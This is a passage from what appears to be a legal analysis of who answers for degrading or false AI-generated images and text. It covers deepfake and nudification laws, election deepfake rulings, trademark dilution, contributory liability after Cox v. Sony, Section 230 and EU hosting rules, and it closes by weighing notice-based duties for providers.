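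The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should first enforce those it has.

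Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual pictures of real people without consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) notes that the ban covers systems without reasonable safeguards as well as those built for the purpose. Michael McNamara, an MEP who negotiated the ban, justified it by citing the humiliation of "real people, overwhelmingly women", as quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. This argument rests on dignity, so an organization could not make it on its own behalf.

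Minnesota passed a similar ban in May 2026 with a single vote against it. xAI sued in late July, five days before the law took effect, and lost two attempts to suspend it. Judge Donovan Frank rejected the second on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his two main reasons: a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, and xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such pictures. The state can therefore fine companies while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports, but the court has not yet decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

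### Rights against any realistic imitation

Two proposals would go beyond sexual pictures and give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations. The American proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and visual likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized replica (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). Ordinary people would have the same right as celebrities. A version introduced in 2025 exempted news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica was sexually explicit.

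The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that three Republican senators who supported it still had First Amendment concerns. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, opposed it. They fear a "heckler's veto", in which platforms delete lawful material because someone has complained, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The House committee had not taken up its own version at that point, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

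Denmark's government has proposed a copyright provision, section 73a, that would prohibit publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent until 50 years after the person's death, according to Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self*. Caricature, satire, parody and social criticism are exempt unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger someone's rights or essential interests. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, still described the provision as a draft on 1 June, a month before it was due to take effect. Cyprus had already adopted a right of its own in March, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

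Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) object to the use of copyright, arguing that it exists to encourage creative work and that a face is not a work its owner created. One practical reason for using copyright is that platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that a national right would require platforms to block the material only in Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see it.

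The Danish text makes an exception for satire, but a realistic joke that many viewers believe may be both satire and misinformation. The text would let a court treat such a joke as misinformation if the danger is serious enough. American judges have been much less willing to let legislators distinguish satire from misinformation in elections.

### Courts and election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted an imitation campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. An AI-generated copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed two laws against deceptive election content on 17 September. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by the Hamilton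 Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble also brought challenges.

One of the laws, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive content about candidates. Judge John Mendez held in August 2025 that the law conflicted with Section 230, but did not rule on the free-speech objections (US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025)). California appealed, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026.

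The other law, AB 2839, targeted people who spread realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Later that month Mendez found it unconstitutional in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), but the injunction protects only Kohls and the two others who had sued over that law.

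A central objection was that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because a fake that harmed a candidate could be illegal while an equally false one that flattered the candidate was not. Mendez relied on the Supreme Court's decision about the clothing label FUCT, which VIP Products also used against the tarnishment statute. A trial judge's ruling on election law does not bind courts in trademark cases, but it shows that at least one judge accepts that a law against harming reputations can penalize a viewpoint.

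Mendez also distinguished AB 2839 from defamation law, which requires actual harm and lets only the injured person sue. The bill required only a likelihood of harm and let anyone who received the content sue, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

California argued that parody was safe under the law because it does not pretend to be authentic. Mendez replied that viewers had mistaken some of these videos for real ones, and that the state had earlier conceded that a voter might believe the Harris video. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video, which suggests that a comedian would struggle to tell.

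The statute permitted satire with a disclaimer, but the required lettering was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez thought this would "kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez found the resulting rule equally hard to justify, because satirists would have had to label their work while people who meant to deceive would not.

Mendez accepted that the state had a real interest in fair elections, so the outcome depended on whether narrower measures could serve it. The order suggested that California could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or lies that actually intimidate voters. The state could also let only injured candidates sue, or it could pay for fact-checking and public education. California's expert answered that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, while the challengers' expert pointed to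 crowdsourced notes already in use on X.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 for much the same reasons. The law prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes, and required a disclaimer throughout every video in letters as large as any others on screen. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), the state did not deny that less restrictive measures existed and argued only that they would be less effective. Its expert agreed that media education helps people recognize deepfakes but thought it would cost more. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirical commentary.

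Both judges reasoned soundly about satire and labels. Their confidence in counter-speech is more doubtful, because a correction would do little if a convincing fake appeared the night before the vote. A defamation suit would also end long after the election. But the constitutional test requires the state to prove that milder measures would fail, and neither state did. A narrow law against fake voting instructions is more likely to survive a challenge than a broad one against fakes that hurt a candidate.

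Minnesota's election deepfake law is still in force, without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the region refused to suspend the law in February 2026. Franson had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for. Kohls could not sue on the evidence presented, because a video labelled as parody is not realistic enough to count as a deepfake under the statute.

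The same Harris video therefore fell within California's law, in Mendez's view, but outside Minnesota's. Kohls's own label was enough in Minnesota, whereas California required one that would have ruined the video. Minnesota's approach restricts satirists less, but people who repost a joke without its label could be prosecuted. X has separately challenged Minnesota's law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge dismissed X's Section 230 argument because X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election.

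Laws on intimate pictures have a stronger legal basis than restrictions on political speech. MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) aired the view that Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude pictures would probably be easier to defend than California's attempt to restrict political speech. Minnesota's highest court had already upheld a law against sharing real intimate pictures in 2020. A fake reveals no real secret, so its victim has to rely more on humiliation and loss of control than on privacy in the ordinary sense. Even so, a ban on fake nudes does not favour one candidate or opinion over another.

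### Three versions of the humiliating image

A politician has the strongest remedies when a fake picture shows them naked with an aide. In the United States, the Take It Down Act lets the politician demand removal within 48 hours without proving actual malice or lost votes, and lets prosecutors charge whoever knowingly published the picture. A forged affair tells voters nothing about the politician, though the publisher might argue that politicians' affairs are a matter of public concern. If the picture shows the politician in underwear instead of naked, the act does not apply, although the humiliation may be nearly as great.

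In the second version, the politician lies drunk in a gutter, fully clothed. The 48-hour rule no longer applies. If anyone can identify the forger, the politician can sue for defamation or, in some states, false light. The right of publicity does not help unless someone uses the picture to sell something. The NO FAKES Act could fill this gap if Congress passed it. In Europe, the politician could already request erasure under data-protection law, and section 73a would fit well because the picture is realistic, false, and not a joke.

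The third version shows the politician as a giant baby in a nappy, throwing food across parliament. American law protects it under *Hustler v. Falwell*, however hurtful it is, and the Danish draft exempts it as caricature. German law is less predictable. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the punishment of an artist who had drawn the Bavarian premier Franz Josef Strauss as a pig copulating with another pig in judicial robes, because it considered the drawings an attack on human dignity. Less than a year later, the US Supreme Court came close to the opposite principle in *Hustler*. The baby image would probably be lawful in Germany too, since it mocks the politician's public behaviour instead of inventing a sexual humiliation.

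Even an obviously satirical image can cause trouble if it subtly distorts a person's face. A German business magazine placed the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body, seated on a crumbling letter T. The scene was plainly unreal, but the magazine had also slightly stretched his face. In 2005 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the satirical setting did not excuse a distortion that viewers could not recognize as one. An image generator redraws the whole face, often with small errors, so it may introduce such a distortion unintentionally.

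### A likeness right for organizations

The politician may have an easier claim than the charity in the poster case. Under a law like the Danish draft, a person needs to show only that the imitation is realistic and that they did not consent. The charity has to win a defamation case while donors are leaving. In some cases, no individual has a claim either. The fake Coca-Cola spokesperson in the Sora test was apparently not a real person, so nobody could object to the use of their likeness.

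Some jurisdictions already give organizations similar protection. A New York statute forbids using the name or symbol of certain charities and other nonprofits for advertising or trade without written consent, even if the organization is not famous. German courts recognize a limited personality right for companies, which protects their standing as businesses and employers.

The main objection is that the human right rests on interests that an organization does not have. In *Uj v. Hungary* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a journalist who had been convicted for crudely insulting a state-owned company's wine. The court described commercial reputation as "devoid of that moral dimension" which dignity gives to a person's reputation. The people who work for an organization keep their own rights, so a chief executive whose face appears in a fake can act without a new law.

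It is also unclear what would count as an organization's likeness. An organization has no face or voice, so the right would have to cover its name, logo, uniforms or shopfronts. Critics can hardly criticize a company without using its name, whereas they can often describe a politician's conduct without imitating the politician. Trademark law covers the same signs but limits the owner's control through requirements such as fame, confusion or commercial use. A likeness right without those limits would have let Jack Daniel's object to the dog toy without proving that anyone thought worse of the whiskey. Large companies also have staff who could send many removal requests, so the concern about a heckler's veto is more serious than with private individuals.

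A general right would therefore be a mistake, and in the United States it would probably face the same constitutional objections as the election laws. A narrower rule against forgery is easier to defend. It could apply when someone knowingly presents a realistic fake as an organization's own statement, or as a genuine recording of its premises or staff, and the fake is false and damaging. That would cover the charity poster and the rat video but not the mascot cartoon. The rule would add little to what defamation law already prohibits, so its value would be a faster procedure that still lets the person who posted the item object.

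A German case suggests that courts can limit even a broader right. In 1986 the carmaker BMW tried to stop the sale of joke stickers that turned its initials into a crude suggestion to have more sex. The Federal Court of Justice ruled against BMW because buyers would see a joke about three famous letters rather than a statement about the company's cars.

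## When a provider answers for what its users make

An organization that cannot usefully sue the person who made a degrading picture may instead sue the company whose model generated it. The company could be directly liable for its own wrong or secondarily liable for the user's. Secondary liability can be contributory, if the company encouraged or helped the user to commit the wrong, or vicarious, if it had power over the user and, in copyright law, also profited from the wrong.

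Many claims over AI output so far have alleged direct liability, because no user asked the model for a garbled watermark or a false accusation. Ziff Davis, for example, accused OpenAI of diluting its marks by providing them in ChatGPT's answers, according to Stein. Secondary liability matters when the model gives users what they requested, as with the mascot cartoon, the rat video and the charity poster.

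### Pharmacists, jewellers and flea markets

The federal trademark statute does not mention contributory liability, so judges developed it from the general law of civil wrongs. The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982). Several companies sold a generic drug in capsules of the same colours as Ives's brand, Cyclospasmol, and some pharmacists put the generic capsules in bottles labelled Cyclospasmol. The Court held that a manufacturer is responsible for a pharmacist's infringement if it intentionally induces the infringement or continues to supply a pharmacist whom it knows or has reason to know is infringing.

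Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, trace the rule on continued supply to a 1946 case about bars that served another cola to customers who had ordered Coca-Cola. Coca-Cola sued the maker of the other cola and lost, because a supplier does not have to refuse customers who merely might cheat.

The Second Circuit applied the test to an online marketplace in *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010). eBay knew that some of its sellers offered counterfeit Tiffany jewellery, but the court held that this general knowledge was not enough. Tiffany had to show that eBay knew which particular listings or sellers were infringing, or had deliberately avoided finding out, and did nothing. eBay had promptly removed the listings Tiffany reported, so it was not liable for its sellers' infringement.

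Other courts have been stricter with defendants, especially with the owners of flea markets and shopping malls. In one case that Bernstein and colleagues discuss, the court upheld a verdict against a mall's operators even though the eyewear company Luxottica had not told them which tenants were selling counterfeits. The jury could reasonably find that a quick look at 130 booths would not have been very burdensome.

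*Tiffany* is a better model for AI providers than the mall case. Someone who walks past a booth full of counterfeit glasses can often recognize them, but a provider whose filter detects a famous logo in a prompt cannot tell whether the user is a critic, a forger or the company's own designer. Under *Tiffany*, a trademark owner would have to tell the provider which account or item was the problem. The provider could then stop serving that user, but unlike eBay, which could remove a listing, it could not recall a picture the user had already saved. A company that lets people download its model has even less control, because it supplies nothing to the user after the download.

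### Contributory dilution

These cases were mainly about infringement. It is less certain that a company can be liable for contributing to someone else's dilution. In *Tiffany*, the trial judge assumed such a claim might exist and rejected it for the same reasons as the infringement claim. Tiffany did not pursue the point on appeal.

A few trial courts have considered the issue more fully. When the handbag maker Coach sued Gata, Gata argued that contributory dilution was not a valid claim. The court consulted three earlier cases and a leading trademark treatise that approved of the concept, according to Finnegan (2011). Coach brought the same kind of claim against the operators of a Maryland flea market in *Coach, Inc. v. Farmers Market & Auction*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. According to Midpage's case summary, *Coach, Inc. v. Farmers Market*, the judge accepted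 the claim in 2012 because Coach had alleged that the operators knew what their vendors were doing, or chose not to know, and kept renting them space. These cases are modest authority for holding an AI company liable. The flea market vendors were selling goods, so the noncommercial exclusion did not block Coach's claim.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

In March 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove in copyright cases. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices in roughly two years about connections used to share music illegally. Sony and other music companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement during that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

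In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent in only two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, for example by advertising file-sharing software as a way to get copyrighted music. Or it can show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

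Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability without good reason. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, relying on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The plaintiffs in that case had sued social media companies over an ISIS terrorist attack because the platforms hosted the group's propaganda and their algorithms promoted it. The Court rejected the claim because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment and had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack to help it succeed. Sotomayor thought Cox also lacked the necessary intent, because a notice identified an internet connection but not the person in the household who had used it.

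An AI provider often has more information than Cox did, and may have a record of the account, the prompt and the finished picture. Sotomayor's approach could therefore be riskier for an AI provider than it was for Cox, although a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" what is in a log that no employee has read. Under Thomas's rule, the log matters only if it helps prove that the provider encouraged infringement or built its service for that purpose.

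In *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, Sprigman (2026) approves of much of the result but faults the majority opinion for mishandling the concept of intent and for an "absence of reasoning".

The post *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* on Eric Goldman's blog notes that *Cox* did not change vicarious liability. But vicarious liability is narrow in trademark law. Courts generally require something like a partnership between the two parties, or joint control over the infringing product, and an ordinary chatbot subscription involves neither.

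### Whether the ruling extends to trademarks

*Cox* is a copyright decision and does not mention *Inwood*. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, copyright scholar Tyler Ochoa predicted that trademark defendants would invoke *Cox* anyway. In July 2026, a federal court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a contributory trademark claim against a commercial landlord in *Pepaj v. Barcode*. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the court said the claim came nowhere near the *Cox* standard but expressly left open whether the claim had to meet that standard.

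Bernstein and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, think *Cox* should lead courts to narrow *Inwood*. Judges created contributory liability for both copyright and trademark infringement from the same general law, and online companies face similar difficulties policing either kind. The Supreme Court also described the trademark test in 1984 as the narrower of the two. If *Inwood* stays as it is, trademark owners will now be able to prove contributory liability more easily than copyright owners, and may bring trademark claims for that reason.

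These are good arguments for the Supreme Court to reconsider *Inwood*, but lower courts cannot overrule it. They could more easily adopt the Supreme Court's 1984 paraphrase of the test, which left out "reason to know" and described a supplier who actually knew that a particular merchant was mislabelling goods. That reading would preserve the central rule of *Tiffany* and cast doubt on the flea market cases. Under it, a trademark owner who sends a provider a precise complaint about one user would still have an argument, but would probably have none if courts applied *Cox* in full.

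Even then, a provider that promoted its generator as a way to make any brand look disgusting would risk liability for inducement. Film studios are making a similar argument in their copyright case against the image generator Midjourney. They contend that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

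### A claim that the newspapers gave up

*Cox* affected AI litigation within months. In April 2025, Judge Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York had allowed the New York Times and other news organizations to pursue a contributory copyright claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, which argued that users infringed when they made chatbots reproduce articles. The companies relied on a 1984 decision that protected Sony's video recorder because people could use it lawfully. Stein replied that Sony's contact with its customers had ended when it sold them the recorder, whereas the AI companies had an "ongoing relationship" with their users because a chatbot responds to each new prompt.

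Stein also noted that Sony had not built its recorder out of other people's works. He compared the AI companies to the producer of an unauthorized film of *Ben-Hur*. In 1911, the Supreme Court held that producer liable for infringing exhibitions by others. The producer had supplied both the work and the means of showing it.

Neither comparison is very persuasive after *Cox*. An internet provider also has an ongoing relationship with its subscribers and could end it by cutting off their connections. Thomas interpreted *Ben-Hur* as an inducement case because the producer had advertised the films for the infringing use.

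OpenAI asked for judgment on the contributory claims in June 2026 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard*, 2026). The Times did not defend its claim. It proposed a new one accusing Microsoft of designing a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models on copyrighted works (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). The new claim was apparently meant to fit *Cox*'s category of tailored services. In August, Stein refused to allow it because the newspapers had not shown good cause for adding it, according to the orders quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World. He dismissed the old claim with prejudice. Music publishers had already dropped their secondary liability claims against Anthropic.

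Because the newspapers conceded, Stein did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. His point about an ongoing relationship could still be useful in a trademark case, since under *Inwood* a company is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows is infringing.

### If the user did nothing wrong

A trademark owner who wants to hold a provider responsible for a user's mockery has a more basic problem than proving knowledge or intent:

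1. A provider can be secondarily liable only if the user has committed a wrong.
2. A user who makes a degrading picture as a noncommercial joke does not commit actionable dilution, however famous the mark is.
3. The provider therefore cannot be secondarily liable for dilution by that user.

The first premise is well established. In the newspapers' case, Stein listed direct infringement by a third party as the first element of the contributory claim. The owner must prove that a user broke the law, but does not have to sue that user or even know who that user is.

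An owner might attack the second premise by citing the statute's wording, under which exempt uses "shall not be actionable as dilution". The owner could argue that a user's joke, like the song about Barbie, still dilutes the mark, and that the noncommercial exclusion only bars a suit against the user. This argument is weak because the exclusion covers the use of the mark, whoever the defendant is. If owners could sue providers over exempt jokes, providers would refuse to make them, and users would lose much of the freedom the exclusion gives them.

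A stronger objection is that the provider itself uses the mark commercially when it charges for the picture. On this theory, the provider could be directly liable even if the user did nothing wrong. A 2021 case about Redbubble, a website that arranges for manufacturers to print users' designs on clothing, gives the theory some support. Ohio State University sued over shirts with its marks, and a federal appeals court held that Redbubble could be directly liable because the shirts would not have existed without its business. Like Redbubble and unlike eBay, an image generator brings a new item into existence.

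The owner could also cite a 1996 copyright case about a Michigan copy shop that sold students bound copies of their course readings. The court judged the shop by its own commercial purpose rather than the students' educational one. By the same reasoning, a provider could not defend its sales by pointing out that the user was joking.

Under the Barbie decision, charging money does not make a use commercial. A picture of a mascot as a war criminal does not propose a sale, even if the user pays $20 a month for the service that made it. The provider also does not use the mascot to identify its own product, as a clothing label would. Getty's pending case in California may show how the exclusion for noncommercial use applies to a provider, but it concerns watermarks that users did not request.

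A trademark owner has a much stronger objection if the provider puts a user's cartoon of the mark in an advertisement for its image generator. The provider would then be using the mark to propose a sale, and the user's joking intent would not excuse that. The same may be true if the provider sells mugs or T-shirts with the cartoon on them. In both cases, the owner would still have to prove that the mark is famous and that harm is likely.

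Another objection is that some users sell what they make. If an artist uses the war-criminal mascot as the logo of a clothing label, the noncommercial exclusion no longer protects the artist, so the second premise is false for that user. To hold the provider liable, the owner would still have to prove that the clothes were likely to harm the mascot's reputation, persuade the court to recognize contributory dilution, and show that the provider continued to help after it knew, or under a broad reading of *Inwood* had reason to know, about the clothing business. A provider usually cannot tell from a prompt what the user will do with the picture. The owner could notify the provider in a letter that identifies the account and the shop, but the provider would then be responsible only for what it did after receiving the letter.

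Neither objection makes providers generally responsible for mockery by their users, but the argument protects them only from dilution claims. If the restaurant chain can prove the elements of defamation, it can at least point to a wrong by the user who made and posted the rat video.

To hold the provider liable for that wrong, the chain would probably have to show that the provider aided and abetted the user. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute and defamation is a matter of state law, but many states draw on the same general principles. A provider that offers its video generator to everyone on the same terms would have a good defence. That defence would be weaker if the chain had warned the provider that a particular user was making fake hygiene videos and the provider kept generating them for that user.

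### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, can defeat an otherwise provable defamation claim. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and complained to AOL, but the court held that AOL was immune even after receiving notice. A platform that hosts the rat video or the charity poster can expect the same protection from a defamation claim.

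It is much less clear whether this immunity protects a company whose model generated the text or image. The statute protects a service only from liability for information provided by "another information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore lose its immunity by helping to create the content. In 2008, the federal appeals court for California held that a website counts as responsible if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A website that merely gives users neutral tools, such as a blank comment box, remains immune.

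An AI company could argue that its model is a neutral tool and that its output comes from other people's prompts and training data. This argument is weakest when the chatbot answers an honest question by falsely accusing the regional firm of fraud, because the accusation came only from the model. The model may have learned every word from other people's writing, but human authors also learn their words from others. The provider has a better argument if the chatbot accurately quotes an accusation from a website.

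The rat video is a harder case because the user invented the accusation and the model made it convincing. If the user had typed only "a restaurant kitchen" and the model had added the rats and the chain's logo, the provider would clearly have contributed to the falsehood. When the user asks for both, the provider can argue that it only carried out the request. The chain could answer that viewers believed the video because of its realistic detail, which the model supplied. American courts have not settled this, and OpenAI won *Walters* on other grounds.

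Immunity is also doubtful when the provider and the platform are the same company. X is hosting someone else's information when a user uploads a picture, but if Grok makes the picture and posts it from its own account, the company can hardly claim that the post came entirely from another person.

### The exception for intellectual property

Section 230 does not affect laws "pertaining to intellectual property", so its immunity does not cover a federal tarnishment claim. The court applies the ordinary trademark rules, including *Inwood*. This gives lawyers a reason to describe an injury to reputation as a trademark problem, even when defamation fits the facts better.

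Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property also covers rights under state law. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal intellectual property, partly because online services would otherwise have to comply with many different state laws. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the television presenter Karen Hepp had found a photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit's reading would have barred her claim under Pennsylvania's right of publicity, but the Third Circuit allowed it because nothing in the exception limits it to federal law.

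The Third Circuit's reading is closer to the text, since Congress used the word "federal" elsewhere in the same section but not in this exception. The Ninth Circuit's reading is more practical for national services. Which court hears the case could therefore decide the politician's right of publicity claim, if a platform carries an advertisement with the humiliating image, and the charity's claim, if it relies on a state dilution statute. The exception does not cover defamation or false light, because they are not intellectual property claims.

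### Hosting services in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting services more conditionally. A service that stores information for a user is not liable for it as long as the service does not know the information is illegal and acts quickly to remove it after finding out. The rule covers both defamation and trademark infringement. Member states also cannot require platforms to monitor everything users post.

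| Claim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation claim against a platform over a user's video | Section 230 normally bars it, even after a complaint | Possible if the platform knows the video is illegal and does not remove it promptly |
| Trademark claim against a platform over a user's picture | Section 230 does not bar a federal claim, so *Inwood* applies | The same hosting rule applies |
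| Claim against a platform under state or national likeness rights | Depends on the federal appeals court | The hosting rule generally applies, with a possible exception for data protection |
| Defamation claim against a provider over its chatbot's answer | Unsettled, but immunity is doubtful | The hosting rule probably does not apply |

The European rule protects a service that stores information its users provide, and a chatbot's own answer does not fit that description very well. The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews. The Court of Justice had already decided in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose its protection if it takes an active role, for instance by improving how sellers present their offers or by promoting them. Composing the answer itself is a more active role than either.

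Losing the protection does not by itself make a provider liable, because the claimant still needs a substantive right. A private joke with no connection to trade is nearly as hard for a trademark owner to challenge as it is in the United States.

European courts can order a host to remove illegal content even when the host is not liable for damages. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice held that an order could also cover identical posts and, within limits, posts with equivalent content. The charity could use such an order against copies of the racist poster without proving that the platform had done anything wrong.

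A platform may have to act before anyone complains if the content reveals sensitive personal data. In *Russmedia* (2025), someone placed an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court of Justice held that the website's operator had its own duties under data protection law and could not avoid them by relying on the hosting rules. The operator had to identify advertisements containing such data before publication and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to ordinary social media posts. It could help a politician shown in a fake sexual picture, but not a company.

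## What duties providers should bear

Courts have not settled how far a provider is liable for degrading content that its model produces, so judges and legislators can still choose which duties to impose. The lightest would be a duty not to cause harm on purpose. Heavier duties would require a provider to act on complaints, design its system with reasonable care, mark everything the system produces, or pay for harm even when the provider did nothing wrong.

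### Liability for intended harm only

Under the lightest duty, a provider would be liable only if it intended people to use its system for harm, much as *Cox* now requires in copyright law. Supporters can point out that these systems are general tools and that a provider usually cannot tell a critic from a hoaxer. A small company can also follow an intent rule without hiring people to review users' requests.

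Free speech is another reason for this position. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2024) argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing. Defamation and the other established exceptions would still apply, so he does not conclude that providers should be immune.

Perhaps the best argument for immunity from libel claims, as Volokh explains in *The First Stab Theory*, is that an AI answer can be a valuable first attempt at research. The user gets a tentative account of a person or subject and can check it later. If every wrong answer about a named firm could lead to a lawsuit, providers might refuse to discuss firms at all.

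This argument depends on users checking the output. The journalist in *Walters* checked, but one of Wolf River's customers simply cancelled. The provider cannot rely on its terms of use either, because users can waive their own right to complain about errors but not the rights of a firm that never agreed to those terms. This is one reason Volokh, in *Large Libel Models*, thinks a general disclaimer does not prevent liability.

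*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) also opposes categorical immunity. It examines how a provider might be liable for defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and a death that its model's output helped to cause. It finds many obstacles to liability under existing law, which makes a special immunity look less necessary.

An intent rule would help none of the victims in the five test cases. Nobody at the provider wanted to smear the regional firm, and a general video generator has many uses besides making fake footage of rats. The rule would matter only for unusual products, such as an app whose maker advertises it as a way to humiliate politicians.

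### Acting on complaints

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh proposes a somewhat heavier duty based on existing American law. He argues tentatively that a provider may act with actual malice if it learns that its software is producing a particular falsehood and refuses to act. Robby Starbuck's case against Google relies on much the same idea. In practice, providers would need a system to receive complaints and block the falsehoods they identify.

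Since there is no stored post to delete, the provider has to block the false claim each time the model answers. Suppose the regional firm sends the provider the prompt, the answer and a court search that shows no fraud case. The provider could add a check on each draft answer before the user sees it. If the draft mentions the firm together with fraud, the system looks for a source and removes the accusation if it finds none. Staff would then test the check with differently worded questions. The check is better than a ban on the words, because someone may sue the firm for fraud next year, and a ban would block accurate answers about the case.

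The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, has proposed a narrower version with three conditions. The answer must contain a concrete factual allegation that nobody can reasonably trace to an underlying source. The user must not have asked for the falsehood or supplied it. The complaint must identify the exact prompt and output. The institute would not hold the provider liable if a user asked the model to invent a scandal about someone, though it thinks the model should ideally refuse.

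The second condition makes sense for text, since anyone who can ask a model for a false accusation could write one without it. It makes less sense for the rat video, because few people could have produced footage that convincing without the model. The institute's proposal would therefore help the regional firm but not the restaurant chain or the charity.

The main objection to any notice rule is that companies will complain about true reports as well as false ones. A provider gains little by keeping a critical sentence about one firm, and it risks a lawsuit if it does. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring evidence that the statement is false and by penalizing knowingly false complaints. They would also have to exclude opinions and jokes, or a company could use the procedure against a cartoon of its mascot.

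OpenAI already offers some rights holders more than that. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI said in October 2025 it would block any copyrighted character at the rights holder's request. The block would apply to the character itself, so the mascot's owner could keep a cartoon off that service even if it could not stop the cartoon in court.

A notice rule also leaves the first victim without compensation, and a firm cannot complain about an answer it has never seen. Still, a provider that has good evidence of a specific falsehood and does nothing is hard to defend. A duty to act on such evidence seems the least the law should require for false statements about companies.

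### What providers forbid and what their tools produce

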